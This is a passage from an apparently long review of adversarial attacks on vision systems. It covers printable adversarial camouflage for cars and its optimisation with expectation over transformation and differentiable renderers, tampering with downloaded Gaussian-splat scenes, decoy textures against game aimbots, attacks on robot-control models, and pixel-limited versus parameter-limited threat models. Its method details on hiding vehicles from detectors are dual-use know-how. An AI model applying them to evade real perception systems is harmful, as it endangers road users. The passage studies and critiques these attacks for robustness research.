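Suppose the optimised pattern has neighbouring patches of brightness 0.2 and 0.8, a contrast of 0.6. A printer that can only produce values from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the contrast to 0.4. If haze and glare replace 30% of the light from the car with an even grey, the contrast falls to 0.28. At a distance, each camera pixel covers parts of both patches. If this halves the remaining contrast, it falls to 0.14, less than a quarter of the contrast in the render. The camera's software then adjusts the colours, removes noise and compresses the file before the detector receives the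 image.

Gloss is harder to account for than lost contrast. Car paint reflects the sky and the street, and the reflections move across the pattern as the car turns. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, note that differentiable renderers simplify such effects or leave them out. The surface's shape also matters, because a flat print stretches around a curved door.

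An attacker can take printable colours into account during the optimisation. *RenderBender* describes a non-printability score, which multiplies a colour's distances to all the colours p that the printer can produce:

NPS(x) = Π_p |x − p|.

The score of a colour x is the product of its distances to the printable colours, so it is 0 if x is printable. For a printer with only the greys 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a grey of 0.65 scores 0.45 · 0.15 · 0.15 ≈ 0.01, while white (1) scores 0.8 · 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.08. Adding this score to the attacker's objective favours printable colours but does not account for lighting or the camera.

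### Averaging over many renders

The main response to changing conditions is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker optimises the pattern's average effect over many conditions:

minimise E[ C( f( R(T, c) ) ) ] over T, with c drawn from D.

Here T is the texture map, and c is a set of conditions, such as camera angle, distance and lighting, that the attacker draws from the distribution D. R is the renderer and f is the model. The loss C might be a detector's confidence that a car is present.

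Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker draws m sets of conditions, renders the object under each and averages the gradients:

g = (1/m) · Σ_j ∂C( f( R(T, c_j) ) ) / ∂T.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so g is correct on average. The attacker draws new conditions at every step, which prevents the pattern from fitting one particular batch.

The table gives invented slopes for two points on a car's texture map. Each slope is the change in the detector's confidence per unit of added brightness.

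| Conditions | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Left side, noon | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Left side, dusk | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Front, noon | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Front, dusk | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | −0.3 | 0.0 |

An attacker who used only the first render, from the left at noon, would mostly brighten B, because that lowers the confidence three times as fast as brightening A. EOT brightens A and leaves B unchanged, so its pattern is less effective in that render.

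The estimate is noisy. With eight random renders per step, the average slope for B would typically be off by about 0.4, more than the true slope for A, but these errors largely cancel over a long optimisation. *R-PGA* used eight renders per step for 20,000 steps, or 160,000 renders.

Athalye's team used EOT to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from many angles. The turtle became the best-known demonstration that an adversarial object can keep working when the camera moves. According to Liu, Yan and colleagues, later physical attacks adopted EOT as a basic technique, and some simulated more kinds of change. For instance, Xu and colleagues also simulated how a surface distorts when they designed adversarial T-shirts.

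In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization* (2022), Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues used PyTorch3D to optimise a 3D model's texture over several views and random backgrounds, so that classifiers would label a tank as an ostrich, for example. They computed the gradients from six classifiers together, four of which were adversarially trained. Including these four produced patterns that had recognisable features of the target class and transferred better to other networks. The test used 1,008 rendered images, from six target classes, eight views and 21 backgrounds, so it measured robustness to new backgrounds and networks within one renderer.

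EOT can't correct an error that all the sampled renders share. If the renderer never produces glare, sampling more renders won't make the pattern robust to it. Much of the later work on vehicles has therefore focused on improving the renderer.

### Repairs to the renderer

In 2022, Wang, Jiang and colleagues published FCA, a camouflage that covers a whole car and is intended to work from long distances and when objects hide part of the car. They rendered an Audi with Kato's renderer and placed it in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Kato's renderer supports only simple lighting, so the rendered camouflage could not show the shadows and reflections of the simulated street.

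Suryanto and colleagues addressed this the same year with DTA. They trained a network to imitate how a photorealistic engine changes the look of a car's surface, then computed gradients through the network. Their 2023 method, ACTIVE, added tri-planar mapping. This projects a flat pattern onto the object from three perpendicular directions, so the same pattern can cover complicated shapes and different vehicles.

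RAUCA, by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, added weather and light, using a second network to extract these conditions from the surroundings and apply them to the rendered car. Its 2025 successor, RAUCA-E2E, optimises the flat texture map directly to reduce sampling errors. Two other methods from 2025 changed how the attack uses its gradients. GCAC corrects for views that sample the pattern at different densities or require conflicting changes to it. GRAC models how light interacts with the surface and reweights the gradients.

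### Two renderers for one picture

Liu, Yan and colleagues divided each picture between two renderers. CARLA's engine draws the street and the unpatterned parts of the car realistically. PyTorch3D draws the patterned panels from the same camera position, and a mask P combines the two images:

I = P · I_d + (1 − P) · I_p.

P is 1 on the patterned panels and 0 elsewhere. I_d comes from the differentiable renderer and I_p from CARLA. The pattern affects only I_d, so the attack works without a gradient from CARLA. During optimisation the detector receives a realistic street and car, although the panels still have the differentiable renderer's simpler lighting. The team also adjusted how the flat texture map wraps around the car to reduce stretching.

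In a simulated test on 704 images from places not used in the optimisation, a pattern computed against the detector Faster R-CNN succeeded 89.8% of the time against that detector and between 83.1% and 99.2% of the time against five others. Random coloured squares on the same panels succeeded between 22.3% and 47.1% of the time, so part of the effect comes simply from the presence of an unusual pattern.

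For the physical test, the team put the patterns on a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala and filmed it on a turntable. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector still found the car.

| Pattern on the model car | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR | DINO | DDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 62.5 | 84.1 | 80.7 | 58.0 | 78.4 |
| Random squares | 81.8 | 44.3 | 95.5 | 69.3 | 45.5 | 70.5 |
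| FCA | 68.2 | 28.4 | 87.5 | 54.5 | 5.7 | 69.3 |
| Two renderers and adjusted wrapping | 9.1 | 1.1 | 70.5 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| The same, without the CARLA renderer | 50.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.8 | 31.8 | 28.4 |
| The same, without adjusted wrapping | 45.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 47.7 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| More natural-looking version | 64.8 | 28.4 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 53.4 |

Without the second renderer, YOLOv3 detected the camouflaged car more often than the plain one. Leaving out the adjusted wrapping weakened the attack by a similar amount, so the fit between the flat print and the car's curved panels mattered about as much as the realism of the scene.

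Success in simulation poorly predicted some of these results. SSD missed the car in most simulated tests but detected the model car in 70.5% of frames. In simulation, the natural-looking pattern succeeded against Faster R-CNN 76.8% of the time, only 13 percentage points less than the main pattern. But Faster R-CNN detected the model car in 64.8% of frames when it had the natural-looking pattern, compared with 9.1% when it had the main pattern.

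The sample was probably small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/88, which suggests that the team scored 88 frames per pattern, so the 1.1% for YOLOv3 would be a single frame. The comparison with FCA is also uneven, because the team had to print FCA's pattern from rendered views, which may have distorted it. FCA colours each triangle of the 3D model separately and has no flat version to print.

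### A scene that the attacker can relight

PGA, a 2025 method from the same group as *R-PGA*, also used Gaussian splatting but could not simulate changes in lighting. *R-PGA* adds relighting, and its attack changes only the base colour of each Gaussian.

The team first tried to separate material from light across the whole street. The reconstruction failed because the photographs covered the edges of the scene too sparsely, and errors in shape, material and light made one another worse. They therefore used relightable blobs only for the car, and trained an image-translation network on CARLA pictures to change the background to match the new light.

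*R-PGA* also departs from plain EOT, because a good average can hide complete failure from one direction. For example, one pattern might leave the detector's confidence at 0.3 from each of ten directions, while another leaves it at 0.1 from nine and at 1.0 from the tenth. The second scores better under EOT because it averages 0.19, even though the detector always finds the car from the tenth direction. *R-PGA* mapped three earlier camouflages and found that all of them failed at similar angles, which it attributes to the shape of the car and the parts without camouflage.

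The method therefore keeps a running difficulty score s_i for each combination of angle, distance and light, and draws combination i with probability

P_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_k/τ).

If the scores equal the current losses L_i, this sampling follows, on average, the gradient of τ · log Σ_i e^(L_i/τ), a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. The effect is mild with the team's setting of τ = 1. If each score is a confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest combination is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the easiest once the high starting scores no longer affect the sampling, so the attack still often uses easy views.

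The team compared the methods on 4,320 CARLA images each, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and views from ground level to directly overhead. They computed their own pattern against YOLOv3 and also tested it on five other detectors. For the physical test, they photographed a 1:24 Audi Q5 about 1,200 times per method. The scores are average precision, which reflects both how many cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area.

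| Camouflage | Simulator, average of six detectors | Toy car, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.913 |
| FCA | 0.476 | not tested |
| DTA | 0.324 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.238 | 0.328 |
| RAUCA | 0.226 | not tested |
| GRAC | 0.216 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.179 | 0.562 |
| PGA | 0.157 | not tested |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.133 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.068 | 0.284 |

The simulator scores improve roughly in order of publication, and *R-PGA* has the best score in both tests. Its score in simulation was 0.068 (lower is better), which rose to 0.126 without the relightable materials, 0.107 without the altered backgrounds and 0.097 without the difficulty scores. Each addition therefore helped, at least in the environment that supplied the background network's training pictures.

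On the toy car, the lead over ACTIVE was only 0.04. The team ran all the competing methods itself, and two of the paper's tables differ on which methods got several of the YOLOv3 simulator scores. In both tables, GCAC and GRAC beat ACTIVE against YOLOv3 in the simulator, but ACTIVE did much better than both on the toy car, so a better simulator score does not guarantee a better physical camouflage.

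The two tests also covered different conditions. Half of the simulated camera angles were steeper than 45°. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that a pretrained detector's accuracy dropped rapidly at such angles, even for plain cars, and that it labelled some cars seen from above as mobile phones. This may explain why YOLOv3 scored only 0.525 on plain cars in CARLA but 0.913 on the plain toy car, which the team photographed from 30° and 60°. The toy car was 20 to 50 centimetres from the camera, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size, while the simulated distances reached 20 metres.

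On the toy car, *R-PGA*'s pattern was still less effective in strong or low light. YOLOv3 scored 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light. In simulation, the pattern had much less effect on two vision foundation models, lowering GLIP's score from 0.94 to 0.67 and DINO's from 0.90 to 0.74. *R-PGA* includes no random pattern for comparison, so any conspicuous decoration might have caused some of these drops.

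### Appearances that exist only in the digital scene

*R-PGA* had to remove view-dependent colour because no paint can reproduce it. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses view-dependent colour to tamper with Gaussian scenes that people download to train or test perception systems. The attacker doesn't make a physical object or need gradients from the victim's detector.

The attacker renders the downloaded scene from selected viewpoints and has an image generator edit those pictures, for instance by turning a car's roof into grass. The attacker then fine-tunes the scene by minimising

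α · Σ (difference from the edited pictures, at the chosen views) + β · Σ (difference from the original pictures, at all other sampled views).

The second sum hides the change from other viewpoints. Someone inspecting the car from the ground sees nothing unusual, while a detector overhead receives an image of grass. When the team removed the second sum, the attack was just as strong at the chosen views, but the appearance also changed sharply from other views.

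The table combines results for six detectors. It counts only views in which the detector had found the original object.

| Change | Successful views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car to grass | 333 of 509 | 65.4% |
| Car to road | 258 of 509 | 50.7% |
| Stop sign to clock | 414 of 707 | 58.6% |
| Stop sign to football | 285 of 707 | 40.3% |

In a wider test that also included a chair and a horse, the attack lowered the average detection rate from 70.1% to 25.6%. Two defences for Gaussian scenes raised it only to 28.3% and 26.7%. Neither defence had public code, so Hull and Yang's team rebuilt both and checked them against the published results.

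The attack reduced detection from above by about the same amount when the blobs' colour could not vary with the viewpoint, so view-dependent colour hides the edit but does not cause the missed detections. Many of the edited pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person might also miss a car covered in grass. The detector's output may be correct for the picture it receives, and the harm comes from a scene that no longer shows what its user believes it contains. Hull, Yang and colleagues do not cover physical versions of the attack.

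### Camouflage inside a game

A video game removes much of the gap between simulation and use because the final picture is itself a render. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* to defend against visual aimbots, cheating programs that run an object detector on the game's picture and aim at any player it finds. Ordinary anti-cheat software doesn't detect these programs because they don't touch the game's memory.

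The defence uses two sets of adversarial textures. Camouflage on the player models lowers the detector's confidence, and decoys on walls make the detector find a player where a person would see only brick or plaster. Wang and Zhang's team optimise both sets using EOT over random distances, angles and lights, a method they call expectation over renderings, and limit how much each colour value can change. The camouflage must also work against random backgrounds.

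The textures were computed against YOLOv5n, a small detector, and tested mainly on the larger YOLOv5s that the aimbot used. Across 51,200 sampled renderings, camouflage lowered the detector's average confidence from 62.3% to 16.0% and hid the player 85.1% of the time. Decoys drew detections in 96.9% of 122,880 renderings.

The camouflage was weaker at wide angles. For one range of side views between 45° and 60°, it worked 66.7% of the time at short distances and 39.1% at longer ones. The decoys were less effective on larger detectors, attracting YOLOv5m 85.5% of the time and YOLOv5l 58.8%, so a cheater could weaken the defence by switching to a larger model.

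The decoys also provide evidence of cheating, because an aimbot repeatedly locks onto an empty patch of wall, which a person has no reason to do. Twenty people each played two matches of Counter-Strike 2, one honestly and one with the aimbot, on a map with 16 decoys. The system flagged players after three suspicious encounters and classified all 40 matches correctly.

It made one false alarm in 306 encounters in the honest matches. From this, the team calculates a chance of about 1 in 29 million that an honest player is flagged in a match. That is the probability of three false alarms in exactly three encounters, but players had about 15 encounters per match, and false alarms in any three would be enough to flag them. Accounting for this raises the estimate to about 1 in 63,000. A single observed false alarm is a weak basis for either estimate.

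### From a missed detection to a wrong action

The vehicle camouflage studies measured a detector's output, but a self-driving car acts on much more than one frame. In the turntable test, Faster R-CNN still found the camouflaged car in 9.1% of frames. If frames were independent, the detector would find the car at least once in one second of 30-frame-per-second video about 94% of the time. But frames are not independent, and the misses may cluster at certain angles, so a driver approaching from one of those angles could go several seconds without a detection. Whether one detection is enough also depends on the software that tracks objects between frames, and other sensors may find the car anyway.

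*R-PGA*'s simulations covered distances up to 20 metres, and its toy-car test covered the equivalent of up to 12. A car on a fast road would have to start braking from farther away. At 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. None of the camouflage results above measures collisions, late braking or other wrong manoeuvres, which a test of the whole system would have to do.

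Recent studies attack the vision-language-action models that steer robots. They come closer to answering this question because they measure whether the robot completes its task. Each movement changes the next camera image, so a robot may recover from a brief error or move further off course.

This feedback complicates EOT, because the pattern changes the robot's path, and the path determines the views over which the attacker has to average. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) samples viewpoints from short runs in which the robot acts with the current pattern present. The simulator draws the scene, and a differentiable renderer draws only the adversarial object, much like the two-renderer setup for vehicles. *Tex3D* likewise identifies the lack of gradients in standard 3D simulators as the main obstacle. Its tests covered several tasks, in simulation and on real robots, and the highest task failure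 rate was 96.7%. Judging that figure requires knowing how often the robot failed the same task without the attack.

In *UniTexture* (2026), the attacker can repaint one object in the workspace but cannot change anything else, including the instruction and the camera. The attacker chooses a specific movement for the robot to make, then optimises a single texture to cause it across a group of tasks, using renderer settings calibrated beforehand. Causing a specific movement is harder than making the robot fail, since almost any disturbance can spoil a delicate task.

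*DMT-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image generator to propose patterns for ordinary objects such as tablecloths, tests them in complete runs, and uses the outcomes to improve later proposals. It doesn't use gradients through the robot's model or the renderer, but it does use information about which parts of the image the model attends to, so the attacker needs some access to the model's internals. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the attack succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, against 44.7% for an earlier attack. It had the highest success rate in all eight combinations of two models and four groups of tasks. The success rate is conditioned on the robot's performance without the attack, which makes it easier to interpret than a plain failure rate.

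## What is gained and lost by limiting parameters instead of pixels?

The attackers described so far could make very different changes, from recolouring one object on a robot's table to repainting a whole car. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the world, warns against comparing attack success rates directly across threat models. Most threat models for images limit either the pixels or the parameters. The two limits allow different images, so a model can withstand every change allowed under one limit and still fail under the other.

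### The largest gain under each limit

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let J be the matrix of slopes ∂I/∂θ, with one row per pixel and one column per parameter. A small change δ to the image raises the loss by about g · δ. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gains

ε · ‖g‖₁.

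Here ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in g. A small parameter change Δθ alters the image by about J Δθ and raises the loss by (Jᵀg) · Δθ. If each parameter may change by at most ρ, the largest gain is

ρ · ‖Jᵀg‖₁.

The pixel formula takes absolute values before adding up the pixels, while the parameter formula adds first, which lets contributions with opposite signs cancel.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 grey pixels, all with the value 0.5, and each entry of the gradient g is +0.001 or −0.001 at random. Then ‖g‖₁ is 10, and a pixel limit of 8/255 allows a gain of about 0.31. If the attacker can instead move only the brightness slider, which multiplies every pixel by θ, starting at 1, then each entry of J is 0.5. The entries of g typically add up to about 0.001 · √10,000 = 0.1 in magnitude, so Jᵀg is about 0.05, and a 10% change in brightness gains about 0.005.

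That 10% change moves every pixel by 12.75 of the 255 steps, which is more than the pixel limit allows. The pixel limit also allows a faint checkerboard that no slider setting can produce, so neither set contains the other. The slider's set would fit inside the pixel limit only if brightness changes were limited to 6.3%. With several parameters, the condition for fitting inside the pixel limit, for small changes, is that ρ times the largest row sum of absolute values in J is at most ε.

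The slider is weak here because the signs are random. If the model reacts to overall brightness, more of the signs agree.

| Share of pixels with the same gradient sign | Gain under the pixel limit of 8/255 | Gain from a 10% brightness change |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% (random signs) | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 81% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Both formulas hold only for small changes. When an object turns by 60 degrees, g and J change during the rotation, so the attacker has to run an attack or a search to find out how much the loss can rise.

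### Rebuilding a pixel attack from a scene

The first-order comparison helps explain why Zeng and colleagues could rarely reproduce pixel attacks by changing surface normals, light and material. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases.

For small changes, a renderer can produce only combinations of the columns of J. With k parameters and N colour values, these capture on average at most k/N of the squared size of a random pattern. This is 0.01% for the brightness slider and about 0.1% for 147 lighting parameters and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Pixel attacks are not random patterns, but they vary from one pixel to the next in a way that changes in light and material cannot reproduce.

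The surface normals also failed, more likely because of the physics of shading than because they had too few parameters. The normal maps had about 400,000 numbers and the images 602,112 colour values, which is enough in principle to match much of any pattern. But under white light, tilting a matte surface raises or lowers its red, green and blue values in proportion, so no tilt can raise the red and lower the blue. Tilting a surface that already faces the lamp can only darken it.

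The weak search may also have contributed. If it started from the original scene, as the team's other attacks did, its lack of progress left it with a picture close to the original, which AlexNet would label correctly whether or not a better match existed. The 8 cases are therefore weak evidence of what the best possible scene could reproduce.

Zeng's team suggest using this failure as a defence. The defender would fit a scene to each incoming image, render that scene and classify the result, which should remove most pixel attacks. This would require a good fit for every photograph, whereas the experiment began with known scenes. The defence would also do nothing against a parametric attack, because the attacked image already comes from a scene.

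### The case for limiting pixels

A pixel limit requires no knowledge of how an image was made, so a researcher can apply it to any photograph. Liu and colleagues, who want to replace it, concede that it is simple and well-posed. It also covers every small change, whether the cause is sensor noise, compression or something nobody has thought of, while a parametric limit covers only the changes that someone has listed.

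Results under the same pixel limit are easy to compare, and researchers do not have to choose a single limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as the limit grows, so that one curve describes the model's robustness under a given norm. A scene with 14 parameters would need a curve for each parameter and more curves for combinations of them.

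A pixel limit also lets researchers label attacked images automatically. If changes below a certain size never alter what an image shows, every image within that distance of a labelled photograph has the same label, and nobody has to look at the attacked images. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as label propagation. They say the researchers who introduced this distance measure intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise.

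Progress on the toy problem has been slow, but *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field has since moved to language-model problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. Limiting scene parameters carries some of the same risk, since each new list of parameters and ranges defines a new problem.

An attack does not have to be realistic if the aim is to understand models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason unrelated to security for doing this research: small changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not. Ian Goodfellow also defends such basic research in a note to the paper by Gilmer's team, which he co-wrote.

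Pixel limits remain the default even for robots. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a theoretical study of vision-language-action models, calls PGD under an L-infinity limit the field's standard threat model and a conservative baseline. The baseline is conservative only for changes within the limit. A 10% change in brightness, which is common in rooms with windows, may fall outside it.

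### The case for limiting parameters

A limit on parameters can describe a physical change in the scene. Someone responsible for a warehouse robot can find out how far a lamp might swing or how dim the light gets, but has no comparable way to decide whether each pixel might change by 8 intensity levels or 12.

Parametric limits also allow large pixel changes that leave an image looking natural. Liu's team compared attacks whose largest change to any pixel was the same, about 0.82. The pixel attack produced an unrealistic image, while the images with altered lighting or shape still looked like ordinary renderings.

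No single pixel limit can cover such changes, and slight warps raise the same problem. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how much two small photographs changed when a slight rotation and shift caused a network to misclassify them. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and at least one had changed by 0.87.

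An L-infinity limit of 0.87 is useless as a threat model because a limit of 0.5 already lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess. A parametric limit can allow the rotation and exclude the grey image by setting a maximum angle and distance.

Because of these advantages, some researchers have proposed abandoning pixel limits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls for a paradigm shift from norm-bounded robustness to "model-based robustness," in which a model of variation defines the changes a classifier should withstand.

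### Units

A parametric limit depends on the units of its parameters. If no parameter may change by more than 0.1, an object can turn by 5.7 degrees when the angle is in radians but by only a tenth of a degree when it is in degrees. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres shrinks the allowed movement a hundredfold. An evaluator can avoid this by setting a separate range for each parameter, ideally from measurements of how much that parameter varies in use, but must then justify each range.

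Limiting changes to the rendered image, as Zeng's team did, removes the problem. If an angle is measured in degrees instead of radians, its column in J shrinks in proportion, and the set of allowed images stays the same. The team also argue that small image changes guarantee small physical ones because the renderer is continuous, but continuity guarantees only that small physical changes make small image changes. For example, an attacker can repaint the whole far side of a car without changing any pixels in an image of the near side.

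Pixel norms have their own problems with scale. An L2 change of 6 is a root-mean-square change of 28 brightness steps per colour value in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 3 steps in one of 299 by 299. The choice of norm also affects which attack looks most dangerous. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tested four ballot-reading models on 144,000 printed and scanned adversarial examples. Attacks limited by the L2 and L-infinity norms were most effective on the digital images, but after printing, an attack limited by the L1 norm was most effective against three of the four models.

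### Does the correct label survive?

A limit on pixel changes should allow only those that leave the correct label intact. Sharif's team tested this with 399 participants, who chose one of ten labels for each image. One group labelled unaltered images, another labelled images altered to fool only a network, and a third labelled images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

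| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Attack on the network | Attack on the network and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L2 change of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The size of a change therefore did not determine whether people still recognised the image. For the digits, a member of the team redrew a few strokes by hand, and participants were confident in their wrong answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale. For the photographs, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many images had become hard to recognise rather than clearly turning into something else. The limits were also larger than usual. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, three times the usual 8, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that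 smaller changes might not fool people.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the harm caused by measuring image changes with a badly chosen norm. A model is too sensitive if a harmless change alters its answer, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a new correct label. Under a badly chosen norm, some harmless changes are larger than ε*. A robustness limit below ε* does not cover those changes, while a limit above ε* requires the model to keep the old label on images where that label is now wrong.

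The team demonstrated this on handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, they found the closest digit of a different class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes within an L-infinity limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand and showed a mixture of original and altered digits to 40 people. At a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

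One of the tested models had a certificate for this limit, which guaranteed that for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter the model's correct answer. The proof was correct, but many of the answers it protected were wrong for the changed images. The model kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic examples, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples.

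Robust models did worse on these examples than an undefended one. When changes within a limit of 0.3 led people to give a digit a new label, the undefended network agreed with that label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that limit never did. This attack is unusually easy on digits, because a faint grey stroke can turn a 3 into a 5, and limits of 0.3 or 0.4 are far above those for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern that makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, but its size, 16/255, is still twice the usual limit.

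They also prove that no simple distance can fully solve the problem. If a distance always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the task. A threat model, however, needs only a region around each image in which the label stays the same, and this region may leave out many harmless changes.

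*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) restates the objection for ImageNet photographs. It shows changes to a picture of a rose hip that have equal L-infinity size, only some of which preserve the label. Raising the size limit admits changes that alter the label, while lowering it excludes harmless ones. The paper proposes a measure, the PD threat, that gives such changes different sizes depending on their direction and on the image.

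In a 3D scene, the label belongs to the object. A T-shirt remains a T-shirt under any lighting, so the evaluator can keep its label even when the image changes far more than any sensible pixel limit would allow. The label can be wrong if the attacker changes the object itself, as some shape attacks do, or if the image no longer shows what the object is. At zero brightness, for example, every object produces the same black image. People therefore have to check images near the ends of each parameter range, which makes labeling only partly automatic.

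Parametric limits can also make a model too invariant. If an evaluator requires the same answer across a range of hues wide enough to turn red into green, a traffic-light classifier can pass only by ignoring the colour of the light.

### Changes that both limits miss

Many harmless changes fall outside both kinds of limit. Gilmer's team took the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under its own L-infinity limit, and changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got every one wrong. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, used no information about the network's internals, and typically needed six tries.

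Neither change fits within a small pixel limit or would be on a typical list of scene parameters. An evaluator could add "a line across the image" to the list, but only after thinking of it. Pixel limits are therefore better at covering unforeseen changes only when those changes are small.

### Dependence on the renderer

Identically worded parametric limits can allow different images in different renderers, whereas a pixel limit allows the same images whatever software an evaluator uses.

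A limit of "up to 10% more light" allows different pixel changes depending on how the brightness is calculated. A slider that multiplies the stored pixel value by 1.1 raises a pixel of 0.5 to 0.55, a change of 12.75 steps of 1/255. But ordinary image files store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light that reached the sensor. A renderer that includes this conversion multiplies the light by 1.1 and the pixel value by 1.1^(1/2.2) ≈ 1.044, so the same pixel rises to only 0.522, a change of less than 6 steps. A pixel limit of 8/255 would allow the second change but not the first.

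A robustness figure measured under a parametric limit therefore depends on both the model and the renderer. To reproduce it, another team needs the renderer's version, its camera settings, the 3D models and the parameter ranges. Pixel limits avoid this dependence only while the attack stays digital, as the printed ballots show.

### What an attack costs

Neither limit measures how much effort an attack takes. Gilmer's team illustrate this with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes time and expertise, and it may not work on a passing car. Knocking the sign down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. The team also looked for a real system that an attacker could exploit only through imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example.

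The attack that requires the least effort may be to send unaltered images. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker sends ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Sharif's team used a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel attacks that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so this attack would need about 8 tries on average. The undefended ResNet-32 in the recolouring experiments classified 92.2% correctly and would need about 13, so the defended network is easier to attack by this measure.

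Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how well ordinary errors indicate security. He thinks it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it on other models. A predictable pixel attack may be more useful to an attacker than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

Parameters at least make it possible to include cost in the limit. Let c_k be the cost of changing parameter k by one unit, and let B be the attacker's budget. The limit is then

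Σ_k c_k · |Δθ_k| ≤ B,

and the largest first-order gain is B times the highest value of |(Jᵀg)_k| / c_k. The attacker spends everything on the parameter that raises the loss most per pound. Suppose that turning a lamp raises the loss by 0.02 per degree and costs £1 per degree, while painting a panel raises it by 0.5 and costs £100. With £50, the lamp gains 1.0 and half a painted panel gains 0.25. An outdoor attacker who cannot move the sun faces an infinite cost for that parameter. The prices would be rough estimates, but a pixel limit has no place to enter them, because in most real attacks nobody pays by the pixel.

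### Combining limits

An evaluator can require a change to satisfy both the parameter limit and the pixel limit, or allow a parametric change followed by a small pixel change. For the grey picture with random signs, requiring both limits caps the brightness change at 6.3%, and the gain falls to about 0.003. If the two changes are applied in sequence, their gains add up to about 0.32.

Limiting both parameters and pixels suits an attacker who alters the image by changing the scene and also has to avoid notice. Zeng's clipping approximates this combination. In their Blender experiments, Zeng's team instead added a penalty on the image change to the attacker's objective, but this penalty sets no fixed limit on the change.

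Allowing a parameter change and a pixel change in sequence covers more cases than either alone, such as a room that gets darker while the camera adds noise. Laidlaw and Feizi showed with combined attacks that dividing the change this way can also make it less visible.

Combining two limits does not automatically fix their faults. Sharif and colleagues point out that requiring a change to satisfy both still excludes any harmless change that either one excludes. Accepting a change that satisfies either limit still lets in the harmful changes that each one allows.

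### Measuring what people notice

Another option is to limit a distance that imitates human vision, such as one based on SSIM, a similarity score that compares the structure of two images and equals 1 for identical ones. Sharif's team found that SSIM can score similar images low and different images high. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89. A portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95, while the same portrait with added noise scored 0.87.

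LPIPS is computed from a network's internal features, so the definition of the attack then depends on another model. An attacker may find changes that are obvious to people but have a small LPIPS distance.

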